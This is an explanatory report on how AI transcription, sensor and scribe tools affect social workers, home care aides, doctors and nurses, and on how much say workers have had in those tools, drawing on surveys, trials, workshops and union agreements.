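Rare mistakes are hard to guard against. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one draft in 200 contains a serious fabrication and that a social worker checks five drafts a week. She would see one about every 40 weeks, and after months of sound drafts she may well start to skim. But a council with 300 social workers would produce seven or eight drafts with serious fabrications every week, so somebody would soon miss one.

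Reading a summary carefully will not reveal bias that shows only when summaries are compared. Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested for this kind of bias in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He took real case notes on 617 people who received adult social care from an English council, made a copy of each person's notes with the gender swapped, and had several language models summarise both versions. Because the versions differed only in gender, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from how the model treated gender.

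Google's Gemma model produced the largest differences between men and women. Its summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often about men. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. Since councils allocate care according to need, women could receive less of it. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes, so the problem is avoidable.

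Rickman tested models that were openly available at the time, and his results do not establish that any council's tool has this bias. But a social worker using a biased tool would struggle to notice the bias, because she sees only one version of each summary. Every sentence in a woman's summary might be true, even if the tool would have described a man in the same condition differently.

### Responsibility without control

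The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace report's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools". But the survey for Social Work England suggests it was not always clear whether the social worker, her manager or the software company was formally accountable for what AI produced. Many respondents thought social workers should answer for the accuracy of their own records. In practice, then, the person who files the draft is responsible for it, because no one else has clearly accepted responsibility.

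It makes sense for a social worker to be responsible for a record that only she can check, because she was in the room, but less sense for her to be responsible for patterns in a model's output across thousands of summaries, which she can't see. Her council could test for those patterns, but Parker found that councils had no detailed information about how the tools compare on accuracy or bias.

In terms of the job demand-control model, the tool reduces the demand of writing but adds the demand of watching for errors by software that the social worker did not choose. She can decide whether to record and how to edit the draft, but she has much less control over how often it will be wrong. The change is probably worthwhile for a confident worker with time to check, but it may be less so for a new worker with a full caseload. Social work courses have done little to prepare new workers for it.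 Of the survey respondents who had graduated in the past five years, 86% had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

### Who chose the tools

Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that money, staff shortages and administrative pressure drove adoption, and that councils put efficiency savings ahead of evidence about the effects on vulnerable people. Parker describes light-touch pilots and sometimes pared-down purchasing processes, which left little room to gather broad evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

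Some specialist suppliers commit to designing a pilot and an evaluation jointly with each council that uses their tool. This is better than a sales presentation, but a council can take part without consulting any of its frontline staff, and the joint work starts after the supplier has built the product.

Social workers therefore had most influence over the rules for use, mainly because councils had not yet written many. Social workers could also edit each document. Neither Parker nor Social Work England reports that a supplier changed a tool because social workers asked, or that their objections stopped a purchase. Suppliers may well have made such changes without anyone recording them.

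The 24% who used generative AI without their employer's direction could pick the product themselves, but they did so without a council's checks on what happens to the data. Participants in the same research described colleagues who had put personal information into public chatbots. BASW's head of policy, Luke Geoghegan, said one reason for publishing guidance in 2025 was that social workers would come across AI through ordinary web searches even if their employer had not introduced it. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that BASW considered generic tools particularly prone to bias.

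Staff at Peterborough council instead developed an assistant called Hey Geraldine, which draws on an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge to answer colleagues' questions. The government says it answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or some 300 hours in total. Because the content came from a frontline worker's expertise, that worker had influence over the tool's data. The government does not report how the arrangement affected the therapist, who may have welcomed fewer interruptions or may have missed being asked.

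Co-design might not have improved the transcription tool's basic function by much, because social workers already agree that they want less typing, and a company can learn that without a workshop. Their involvement would matter more for questions on which their interests and the council's may differ, such as whether the council can raise caseloads, how much time it allows for checking, and who takes the blame for a sentence the tool invents. These questions don't require a designer, and a council could settle them with its staff and their union before it signs the contract, as the Las Vegas hotels eventually did with their housekeepers.

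### The government's position in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the two departments responsible for social care in England published joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), with a separate quick guide for practitioners. The guidance is mainly for councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care. It is non-statutory, and the departments describe it as a foundation they expect to add to.

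Ministers present AI in social care chiefly as a way to cut paperwork. Their press release promises that it will "slash administrative burden on staff" and give them more time with the people they support. Ministers only imply a benefit to well-being, by assuming that staff who do less paperwork will be happier. The release does not mention burnout, sickness absence or caseloads.

The departments' summary contains little about involving staff. It lists governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight as the guidance's key principles, along with practical advice. "Professional oversight" gives social workers a role in checking what AI produces, but the summary does not mention a role in choosing or designing it. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, did welcome departments working together with practitioners, and said that "organisations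 must take responsibility" for governing AI and supporting its use. If councils act on that, individual social workers would bear less of the responsibility themselves.

Separate government advice for care providers is firmer about staff's duty to check. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026) says that a member of care staff must review any care plan for which an organisation uses AI. It also concedes that there is only limited evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans.

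The government has consulted people about AI in social care. The Department for Education took evidence on its use in children's services until 1 May 2026. In July and August the Social Care Institute for Excellence held discussions, funded by the health department, to inform future guidance. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) lists the participants as technology suppliers, sector partners and people from local authorities. Some of the people from local authorities may have been frontline social workers, but they are not listed as a separate group.

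The November guidance applies only to England. In Scotland, where some of the Ada Lovelace interviews took place, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the heads of health boards and councils in August.

### Measuring burnout among clinicians

Doctors use very similar software, often called ambient scribes. In 2025, researchers in the United States published two randomised trials of its effect on doctors' well-being.

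Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to three groups for two months. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla's tool, and the third carried on as usual. Doctors with Nabla's tool cut the time they spent on each note by about 10% compared with the third group, while those with Microsoft's tool showed no clear saving.

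The researchers also used the Mini-Z, a ten-question survey about burnout, stress and working conditions, which is scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores being better. Both groups of users improved by nearly three points compared with the doctors who had no tool, even though those with Microsoft's tool had saved hardly any measurable time. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one, or listening is less tiring without having to remember everything. A council that measured only the time spent on notes would have missed this benefit.

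Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran the other trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, with 66 doctors and other practitioners over 24 weeks. Everyone eventually received the tool, but in random order. At any point the researchers could compare people who had it with people still waiting, which separates the tool's effect from that of outside events such as a bad flu season. They used the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index to measure burnout, which it defines as exhaustion and detachment from other people. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on the index's five-point scale. The score for professional fulfilment, which covers things like finding work meaningful, rose by only 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

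These results are encouraging, and much better evidence than a pilot that only measures time saved. They share one weakness, which is that participants knew whether they had the tool. People who are pleased with a new tool may report a better mood on a questionnaire for a while.

The results probably carry over to social work in part. Social workers also spend long hours on records, often in the evening, and the tools draft those records in much the same way. But a doctor's visit is usually short and follows a familiar pattern, while a social worker may spend an hour in a noisy kitchen with a family that disagrees about what happened. She would have more to check and, because her record may end up in court, more to fear from a mistake. Much of the strain in social work comes from large caseloads and distressing cases, which transcription tools don't relieve.

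British councils could run such a trial themselves. They introduce the tools to one team after another anyway, so they could draw lots for the order, as Afshar's team did. A rough rule gives the number of people needed for a simple comparison of two groups:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here n is the number of social workers in each group, and d is the expected difference in burnout divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A moderate effect of 0.4 requires 100 social workers in each group, and a small effect of 0.2 requires 400. Assigning whole teams at random would take more people, because colleagues in the same office share a manager and a workload. A single small council could not recruit enough social workers, but several of the 85 councils that already used the same product could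 do so together.

Researchers would need to record working hours, caseloads and sickness absence as well as burnout for at least a year, because managers need time to notice that their staff have hours to spare. If burnout fell in the first two months and caseloads rose by a fifth in the sixth, a study that ended after eight weeks would record only the improvement.

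## Home care aides: an app to record their work and sensors that watch it

Home care aides help older and disabled people with washing, dressing, meals and medicines. They spend whole shifts in their clients' homes, where an agency may track them by phone and a family may watch them on camera. A British social worker, by contrast, can usually decide whether to record a home visit. The National Council on Aging's *New Research Outlines the Promises and Risks of AI Use in Home Care* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 million people in the United States are paid to do home care, and warns that low wages and high turnover threaten its quality.

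Aides mostly work alone, so if a client complains or an agency underpays her, an aide seldom has a colleague who saw what happened. A record of her work could help her a lot, but she has few ways to defend herself if someone uses it against her.

### Work that the care plan leaves out

*I Go Beyond and Beyond* (Ming, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) cites a median wage for aides of $13.02 an hour. Because two-thirds of home care workers work part-time or for only part of the year, their median income was $13,300 a year. In 2021 the researchers interviewed 13 aides in New York City, all women of colour who worked for agencies.

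Doctors and nurses draw up a care plan for each client, which lists tasks such as giving a sponge bath or taking a temperature. The aide reports each finished task on paper, by phone or in an app. Much of the work the aides described was invisible because no care plan listed it. They calmed clients with dementia, one of whom shouted "I'm going to kill you", and kept their tempers when a client called them racist names. Aides also did more unpaid work because they had become attached to their clients. One aide stayed late to keep a blind client company, and another helped with a client's bills and letters because the client had nobody else in New York.

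Families added tasks too. A relative told one aide to clean a bathroom that the bedridden client could not use, and the aide had to work out whether she was allowed to refuse. Aides taught themselves about dementia from YouTube because their agencies had not trained them. They also made urgent decisions alone because nobody answered the phone. By the time one aide spoke to her supervisor about a client who had fallen on her face, she had already done everything the supervisor suggested.

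The agencies' software also created some invisible work. One aide went with her client to the doctor, a common item on a care plan. The GPS clock-in system rejected her location because she was outside the client's home, so she went unpaid for a couple of days and had to explain herself to several people.

A fuller record could show agencies what aides do. One agency trainer admitted to aides, "I don't really know what you guys do". But not every aide wanted her agency to find out. One thought it "better nobody knows what you do", because the agency would then expect more. Ming and colleagues therefore argue that adding boxes for invisible work to an agency's app is not enough, and that aides need more control over what it collects.

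### An app that stores the record on the aide's phone

Much of the same team then tried giving aides that control. For *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) adapted WeClock, an open-source phone app that workers use to record their own hours and conditions. The app collects data but is not an AI model, and it doesn't make predictions or assign work.

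The study's main partner was Healthcare Workers Rising, a non-profit organisation in upstate New York affiliated with 1199SEIU, the largest healthcare union in the country. The other partner was New York Caring Majority, a movement of older and disabled people, family carers and care workers. Fifteen advocates from the two organisations took part over the whole study.

The paper gives different numbers of aides because it counts different groups. Fourteen aides used the app at some point, six of them in a one-week trial of an early version. Thirteen took part in the main trial, and 11 gave the interviews that the findings are based on. The paper says in some places that the main trial lasted one month and in others that it lasted two, and individual aides used the app for four to eight weeks.

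The app collected two kinds of data. In a daily journal, an aide rated her energy or exhaustion on a five-point scale, wrote about her day and ticked any extra work she had done, such as running errands or buying supplies. Meanwhile, the phone recorded her location. By comparing this with her timesheets and pay stubs, the researchers could estimate her unpaid time:

unpaid time = time at the client's home − hours paid

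Suppose an aide's paid shift runs from 9:00 to 17:00, but her phone shows her at the client's home from 8:45 to 17:20. She has worked 35 minutes unpaid. Over five such days, that comes to almost three hours, or about $38 at the median wage.

In the original design, the data stayed on the phone unless the aide chose to share them, and she could stop the sensors whenever she liked. The aides found this confusing. One asked the researchers whether her data were "going through", because she had assumed the app sent them automatically. The aides asked for automatic uploading, so the team added it as an option, and every aide chose it. They were sending their data to researchers who worked with an organisation they trusted, so they might well have chosen differently if their employer had supplied the app.

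Aides and advocates also changed the content. The team merged separate questions about physical and emotional exhaustion, added examples of unpaid work from home care, let aides upload pay stubs and timesheets, and cut the number of steps for sending data. Aides therefore influenced the interface and the data, but the researchers had already chosen the app and its general purpose. The researchers also deliberately gave advocates a large part in the design to spare the aides some effort. As a result, the advocates, who had campaigns to run, had their say before the aides did.

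### What the trial found

The aides wrote 138 journal entries, about ten each, which left many gaps in the record. They reported paying for a bus or taxi 36 times, and arriving early or leaving late 19 times. These figures probably understate the extra work, because aides often did not think of it as extra. One reported very little because "I just did everything I usually do". Another said the journal had made her think about the little things she did without pay.

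In 113 of the entries, aides ticked that they felt satisfied with their work, and in only one that they felt emotionally drained. An employer could quote these totals against a campaign for better conditions, but the totals alone don't show that an aide can find it satisfying to look after someone and still be badly paid for it. The trial did not compare exhaustion before and after aides started using the app, so it cannot show whether keeping a journal improved their well-being.

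The location data were less reliable than the journals. One aide's recorded shifts regularly started too late and were too short, possibly because of a poor internet connection. Such errors hide unpaid work and, in a dispute, could make a punctual aide look late. The researchers often had to ask aides to confirm their hours, which created the kind of work that automatic tracking was supposed to prevent. Only a few aides uploaded timesheets, and they did so with a researcher guiding them.

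Three aides broke or changed their phones during the study. The researchers paid aides $10 for each week of data and called or texted those who stopped sending it. Without the payments and reminders, many would probably have stopped sooner.

### Personal benefit or evidence for a campaign

Aides mostly wanted the app to help them straight away. One did not trust her agency to give her the overtime pay and paid leave she was due, so she wanted her own record. Others hoped to claim for mileage. During the trial, two aides found problems with their pay. One found a difference of about 30 minutes between the hours the app recorded, the hours her employer recorded and the hours on her pay stub. The other noticed while uploading her pay stubs that she had not received overtime pay for a holiday.

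Some benefits were personal. An aide who lived alone liked having somewhere to talk about her day. Another could write down things she could not tell her family without revealing a client's private information. A third read through her entries and decided to spend less on gifts.

But knowing about a problem did not give an aide the power to solve it. One aide said, "I can't defend myself", and wanted support from other workers or from Healthcare Workers Rising. Another thought that recording her working conditions would make no difference.

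The advocates had always been more interested in the combined data. They knew that agencies underpaid aides but not by how much, and a figure might help them negotiate contract terms or persuade a legislator. They also wanted to know where aides spent their time, because aides have no shared workplace where union organisers can meet them. Maps of the aides' locations highlighted one of the places where organisers were already looking for workers, and charts of overlapping shifts suggested when to go there.

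However, the advocates needed far more people to produce statistics. One pointed out that a small agency in the region has 250 to 400 workers and a large one nearly 3,000, so they would need data from hundreds of aides. The aides in the trial were also unusually committed to improving conditions, and advocates wanted to hear from those about to quit. The advocates also wanted different data. New York Caring Majority was focused on a campaign about insurance companies and had little use for unrelated data.

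An aide might therefore have to fill in a journal for months without finding a mistake in her pay, so that a campaign could win something years later. Quicker rewards might encourage her to continue. But one organiser worried that aides who had reported a problem would feel they had done their part and would not join a picket or a strike. On this view, an app that makes individual aides feel better could weaken the collective action that would raise everyone's pay. The trial was too small to test this, and the app could also have the opposite effect, because an aide who discovers how much unpaid work she does may become angrier.

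Aides and advocates also differed about privacy. The advocates expected aides to hide their data from employers, but several aides were willing to share it. One hoped her employer would see "the daily things we have to do". Others saw a danger in sharing, because agencies tell aides not to get attached to clients or do extra things for them, and an honest journal might show that an aide had broken these rules. One aide feared that "saying what we're doing extra might get a person fired". Another turned off location tracking to keep her client's address off the map, but said she would accept a map that showed only the general area.

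Ming and colleagues suggest that advocates could act as stewards who decide on the aides' behalf what to share. This would save aides the effort of making decisions that most of them had not enjoyed. But it would also give control of the record to advocates, who wanted different things from it than the aides did in this study. The researchers caution that advocates' priorities may differ from workers'.

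### What agencies can already buy

WeClock unusually lets workers hold their own data. Most of the AI products in the National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) send data to an agency, a family or a vendor. The report describes uses of AI across 40 responsibilities, 20 for aides and 20 for agencies. The US government's Administration for Community Living funded and hosts the report, but its contents are not official policy.

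Some products monitor the client. Sensi.AI analyses sound in the home for early signs of agitation in people with dementia, then sends advice to the aide's phone. Cameras and pressure sensors in beds and floors detect falls. CarePredict makes a wearable device that detects when someone walks more slowly or goes to the bathroom more often. Other products help employers hire and manage workers. HireVue screens job applicants from video interviews and CVs. The home care network Honor uses AI to match aides with clients by availability, skills and preferences. IBM sells software that predicts which employees are likely to quit, and says it is 95% accurate.

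The National Council on Aging found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of such tools. One of the better studies covered 490 residents of assisted living communities over two years and reported 69% fewer falls and 40% fewer hospitalisations where CarePredict was in use. These results concern residents' health in shared facilities, so they do not show how the device affects an aide who works alone in a private home.

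The report repeatedly claims, with little evidence, that when software takes over a task, workers can spend the time on human contact. Aides have a particular reason to doubt this because most are paid by the hour, and if software reduces the work, an agency or client may buy fewer hours. The report acknowledges that workers may resent software that records their every mistake, and that a program might wrongly label someone a "flight risk". The council's June statement adds that badly designed tools can create extra tasks and stress.

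### Collective speculation about a home full of sensors

A home sensor system would monitor the aide as well as the client, yet researchers have designed such systems mainly around older people and their families. In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) asked care workers to rework the design of one before anybody built it. The title comes from an aide who pointed out that doctors and nurses do not come to help clients onto the toilet.

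Eighteen participants were home aides, all Pacific Islanders who spoke Tongan and English. The other six were certified nursing assistants, who work in nursing homes and similar facilities. Many aides later become nursing assistants, and most of the six had been aides.

The researchers invented a system that combined sensors, cameras and wearable devices with a voice assistant for the client and an app for the aide. In a short video, the system predicts that a client, Mr Jones, is at risk of falling. The voice assistant tells him to sit down and alerts his aide, Maria, who is doing the laundry. She persuades him to do a balance exercise. While he naps, she answers practice questions for the nursing assistants' exam.

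Collective speculation is a workshop method for people with no design training, in which they imagine the effects of a technology and then change it. It has four phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Participants practised on Toilet Buddy, an imaginary toilet that monitors its user's nutrition and stress. They redesigned it three times, using magic, using technology from 100 years ago, and in a way that would get them fired.
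2. **Anticipation.** Each group chose a place and a use for the sensor system, listed the people it would affect, and wrote its good and bad effects on cards.
3. **Implication design.** Each participant picked a good and a bad effect and sketched three changes to the system: one to a device, one to something worn on the body and one to a screen. The changes had to keep the good effect while exposing or preventing the bad one.
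4. **Action.** Two participants led each group in acting out a situation in which a good and a bad effect occurred together. Everyone then designed an object to deal with both.

The warm-up's rules included magic so that people would not worry about what is technically possible, and the threat of being fired so that they would think about their employer. Toilet Buddy also brought out that several aides sometimes used the bathroom in their clients' homes although they were not allowed to, which an ordinary interview might have missed. An intelligent toilet could reveal that they had done so.

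Green and colleagues changed the method to suit people with long shifts and, in some cases, limited English. They ran separate workshops for aides and nursing assistants, each split into two sessions of about three hours. The warm-up took up to an hour instead of 15 to 20 minutes and used three design rules instead of five. Groups stayed together throughout so members could help each other with language, and each had two leaders so one person would not dominate. Participants earned $35 an hour, plus $100 for attending both days.

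Participants enjoyed the workshops, rating them 9.95 out of 10 on average, though this does not measure how much influence they had. Many had already worked several hours that day. Facilitators found "implication design" hard to explain, and some participants ran out of time.

### The harms that aides foresaw

The home aides worried most about their jobs. One said that the system might make work less stressful but could also "cut down our hours". Another asked a facilitator whether it would take her job away, then proposed to "disable the machine". Aides thought that if agencies charged more to cover the system's cost, some colleagues might offer clients cheaper care "under the table", without an agency's protection. One aide had already lost a job when another aide undercut her.

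The nursing assistants also wondered why anyone with a smart home would need a caregiver, but felt their own jobs were fairly safe because their patients needed so much hands-on help. They had supervisors, established procedures and formal qualifications. If a sensor detects that someone is unsteady, a nursing assistant can tell a nurse, but an aide alone in a house may have to decide what to do.

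Participants also expected extra work. The aide would probably have to learn the system, enter information and reassure suspicious clients, and she might be blamed when it went wrong. One aide had pressed a button on a "fancy toilet" that nobody had taught her to use. Hot water burned her client, and she was held responsible.

The aides disagreed about cameras, sometimes within the same group. Several wanted footage as evidence. One described racist clients who pinch and hit, and another said footage would help because families did not believe aides who reported rudeness. But families could also misread a silent video, in which an aide handling someone firmly to prevent a fall might look rough. One aide already received text messages from family members criticising how she treated their mother. Another feared that caregivers would become "slaves to the camera". Some aides did not object to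 supervision, and one wanted the system to remind colleagues who were neglecting their duties before it told the family.

### Fake cameras, mute buttons and guidelines

The participants produced 156 ideas and sketches, including those for Toilet Buddy. Many were meant to keep the camera's protection without its surveillance. One aide wanted a button for logging her activities, so that anyone who watched the footage could also see what she had been doing. Another suggested two cameras, one for the client and one for the aide, with separate privacy settings. Others drew mute buttons, off switches and a sign that would show when the family was watching. There was also a proposal for a "placebo" camera, which would record nothing but still make clients behave.

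From these ideas, Green and colleagues derived five guidelines for designers:

- Fit information and alerts to what each kind of care worker has the training and authority to do.
- Tell workers when somebody is monitoring them, and let them add context, report incidents and switch off sensors under agreed rules.
- Take account of the relationships between clients, families and caregivers, for example by preventing unnecessary oversight.
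- Collect only information that is relevant to care, and let caregivers help decide where the sensors go.
- Support training without replacing hands-on learning. One nursing assistant pointed out that practice questions cannot teach someone to assess a patient's skin.

These guidelines are sensible, but the second depends on who agrees to the rules. A family that pays for both the camera and the aide has little reason to let her switch it off. The workshop method also steered participants away from this problem. In the final phase, they could use magic but could not introduce new laws, and every answer had to be a physical or digital object. Hotel housekeepers gained control over the order in which they clean rooms through a contract, and a contract or a law might protect aides better than a mute button.

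Nobody built the system or promised to act on the proposals, so the aides influenced only an idea. Some rejected that idea entirely, and Green and colleagues respond by arguing that caregivers should help decide when not to use such technology. The aides came from a single community, so aides elsewhere may have different concerns.

### The same record as proof and as a threat

WeClock and the imagined sensors differ in almost every technical respect, but aides saw a similar risk in both:

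| Record | How it could help an aide | How it could harm her |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Proves that she stayed after her paid shift ended | Reveals her client's address, or makes her look late if the GPS is wrong |
| **Journal of extra work** | Supports a claim for higher pay | Shows her agency that she broke its rules |
| **Camera footage** | Proves that a client hit her | Shows her asleep, or makes good care look rough |

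It matters who sees the record first. An aide with WeClock can look at her own data and decide whether to raise a complaint, but a family with a camera may watch the footage before the aide knows there is anything to explain.

However, if the aide has complete control and can delete entries that make her look bad, her employer has a reason to doubt the rest. If she uses one week's data to claim unpaid wages, the employer may ask to see the other weeks too. Records she cannot edit are the most convincing, but they also put her at the greatest risk. An independent steward, such as a union, could keep a complete copy and release only the part relevant to a dispute. Aides would then need a say in the steward's rules, because their aims differed so much from the advocates' in the WeClock trial.

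### When the client wants something else

The aides who asked for privacy from cameras were much less reluctant to monitor their clients. They proposed a body camera, an ankle monitor and even a leash for clients. One thought it would be "a good thing" if the system detected a client with diabetes secretly eating a bar of chocolate. Her reason was the client's health, but families give similar reasons for watching aides. The placebo camera has the same problem, since it protects the aide by deceiving the person whose home it is.

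One aide thought a camera would benefit both her and her client, because she could leave the room while still keeping an eye on the client, who would then have more independence. But no clients took part in these workshops, so none could say whether they would feel more independent with a camera than with an aide in the room.

Bartle, Albright and Dell (2023), in *This machine is for the aides*, studied voice assistants with clients as well as aides. The participants were 25 aides and seven older people who received or had received home care, four of whom came with an aide. The researchers built two battery-powered assistants with identical electronics, one in a red case like a medical kit and one in a dark wooden box. Participants used them to record a client's exercise preference and to check for swollen legs, a common sign of heart failure. For the leg check, the device told the aide to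 press on an artificial skin pad and compare the dent with pictures. It then offered to send the result to the client's nurse or family.

A researcher listened and chose each of the devices' replies from a laptop without telling the participants, a technique known as Wizard of Oz. This let the researchers study how people might use a good assistant without building one first, but it also made the assistants seem more capable than commercial ones of the time. Aides tried an existing design, so the study was closer to user testing than to co-design.

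Aides generally thought they should control the device, but clients imagined using it to call the doctor themselves. One aide expected that a client's family would eventually demand the key. An aide cannot easily refuse such a demand in someone else's home. The device's appearance could also cause trouble. Some clients might not want visitors to see a red medical kit, but several aides thought the wooden version looked like a jewellery box, and one imagined a confused client wondering why her aide was going through her jewellery.

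The hardest conflict was over reporting problems. One aide noticed that a client's foot was swollen, but he told her it was all right. A week later the swelling was worse, so she called her agency. He went to hospital and was angry with her. She asked whether a voice assistant could have a button to turn the volume down, so that she could report a problem without the client hearing.

The client could reasonably want to decide who knew about his health, but his aide had a duty to report the change, and he may have needed treatment. Ten of the 25 aides also disagreed with the researchers' script, which suggested sending the swelling results to both the nurse and the family. They sent the results only to the nurse, explaining that they were not allowed to give a client's medical information to relatives and that some clients did not want their families to have it.

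Bartle and colleagues suggest that an agency could either make reporting optional and respect the client's wishes, or require reports and give aides a discreet way to send them. They recognise that secretly reporting against a client's wishes is ethically fraught and could damage the relationship that care depends on. But if reporting is optional and an aide stays silent, her agency may blame her if the client becomes seriously ill. An agency could instead explain to clients before care begins which changes an aide must report. Clients could still object, but they would know that the aide had not made the rule.

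## AI companies, unions and nurses: how workers' views reach developers

The home care aides who redesigned an imaginary sensor system had no company waiting to use their ideas. Microsoft has said it wants ideas from workers like them. It has a partnership with American unions, and it worked with several hospital groups to develop a documentation tool for nurses. Most accounts of these efforts come from Microsoft and its partners, who have an interest in making them look good.

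### The agreement between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO

In December 2023, the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 American unions representing 12.5 million workers, formed a partnership on AI with Microsoft. In their joint announcement, Microsoft agreed to teach union leaders and workers about AI and to let its developers hear workers' views (Microsoft, 2023). The two also planned to campaign together for policies on skills, such as more apprenticeships.

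Microsoft was to host "labor summits" where union leaders and workers would meet the people who build and sell its AI products, for discussions "intended to co-design" technology centred on workers. The announcement does not specify who would choose among the ideas, or whether Microsoft would explain why it had turned some down. In Bjerknes and Bratteteig's terms, it promised workers participation but not necessarily influence.

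Microsoft also agreed to stay neutral if its own employees wanted to join a union. That could help them, but a nurse who uses Microsoft's software works for a hospital, which has made no such promise.

GeekWire reported that leaders of unions for teachers, nurses and public employees attended a two-day summit at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024. The summit was closed to the press and the public. Asked how workers' feedback would influence products, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said an early example from the company's work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) was automating basic tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations. Teachers may well find this useful, but Microsoft could probably have come up with the idea without the union's feedback.

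AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler raised a harder problem, that AI could lead hospitals to give each nurse more patients. A developer cannot prevent this by improving the software. Shuler said the two sides had not yet disagreed about anything but were only getting started.

Microsoft also had its own reasons to get on with unions. According to GeekWire, it changed its approach to them while seeking regulators' approval to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion, and friendly relations set it apart from companies such as Amazon. Microsoft sets itself apart in this way by holding a summit, even if it doesn't change any products afterwards.

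Some of Microsoft's own workers got a firmer commitment than the chance to be heard that a summit gives. People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* describes a tentative union contract at ZeniMax, a games company that Microsoft owns, with terms on the use of AI at work. Workers can invoke the contract, once it is in force, when they disagree with the company.

### A contract with the developer

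The most concrete result for a union so far is a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools, which Microsoft, the AFT and its New York City affiliate announced in September 2026 after what the AFT calls "months of intense negotiations". The standard is a 30-page memorandum between Microsoft and a teacher training academy that the union helped to create (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*).

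Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a company fact sheet, lists ten protections. Microsoft may not use students' or educators' data to train AI models, with a narrow exception for safety and security. A person must review high-risk decisions. Schools control important new features. If Microsoft does not fix a violation, use of the AI is paused or ended. Since 1 November 2026, any American school district has been able to add these terms to its existing agreement with the company.

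The Las Vegas housekeepers' contracts bound the employers that had bought the software, whereas the school standard binds the company that makes the software. The union can therefore influence the product itself as well as how managers use it. However, the standard becomes legally enforceable only when a district writes it into its agreement (Fortune, 2026), so teachers gain very little in districts that don't.

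Most of the ten protections are for students. Teachers benefit from the limits on data and from human review, but nothing on the list limits their workload or lets them keep the time that AI saves. Sparks reports that the data rules still let Microsoft "improve products" with de-identified records of how people use its tools, and that researchers have often identified the people behind supposedly anonymous data.

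In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft*, written for the children's advocacy group Fairplay, Verghese (2026) acknowledges the agreement's important privacy standards but hopes it will not convince policymakers that they no longer need to restrict AI in schools.

The AFT, at least, has kept asking for restrictions. An earlier article by Sparks (2026) describes how, in May 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for limits on students' use of AI, less than a year after the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies. The union then negotiated with Microsoft while supporting a ban on AI for younger pupils. This is some evidence that talking to a company does not make a union docile.

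It is unclear how much the 2023 partnership contributed to the standard. The AFT belongs to the AFL-CIO and attended the summit, but it credits the standard to direct negotiation. Microsoft also cannot assume that union leaders speak for their members. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from ordinary workers.

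### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also worked with the AFT, joining the union and Microsoft in 2025 to set up the training academy through a five-year, $23 million partnership. The academy teaches educators about AI, which may help them criticise a product but does not give them a way to change it.

The union wants both companies to accept the standard Microsoft accepted, and was still negotiating with them in September 2026. Anthropic had said in July that it was working to align its terms with the union's. When it launched Claude for Teachers that summer, it promised to follow federal privacy law on student records. In August it clarified that teachers might still break that law if they uploaded students' work without their district's approval. This was a significant restriction to discover after the launch, because handling students' work is a large part of a teacher's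 job.

These talks cover the terms on which schools use the products. They do not involve teachers, care workers or other public-service staff in deciding what the products do.

### How Microsoft worked with nurses

Microsoft's nursing tool is part of Dragon Copilot, its AI assistant for clinicians. It is related to the transcription tools that British social workers use, but it produces a different kind of record. Hospital nurses mostly document their work in flowsheets, which are forms with a separate field for each observation. Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft debuts Dragon Copilot AI clinical assistant for nurses* explains that a doctor's conversation can become a narrative, whereas the nursing software has to pick out individual facts and put each in the right field. If a nurse remarks that a patient has eaten half his lunch and rates his pain at three, the software has to make two entries,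 perhaps on different forms.

Novick (2025), in *Introducing the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses*, a Microsoft blog post, describes how it works:

1. The nurse records a conversation with a patient on her phone, or dictates her observations outside the room.
2. The software drafts entries for the hospital's own flowsheets.
3. When she pauses the recording, she sees a preview that highlights missing information.
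4. She checks the entries, with the relevant part of the transcript available for each, and corrects any mistakes.
5. Only the entries she accepts go into the patient's record.

Microsoft's *Transforming the nursing workflow with ambient voice and AI* reports that the company gathered feedback from "hundreds of frontline nurses, nurse managers, and executives" and shadowed nurses during their shifts. It does not give the number in each group. The article names nine healthcare organisations as partners, while Fierce Healthcare reports ten. The four hospital staff quoted in Microsoft's article are all senior nursing leaders, who may know their wards well but do not routinely fill in flowsheets.

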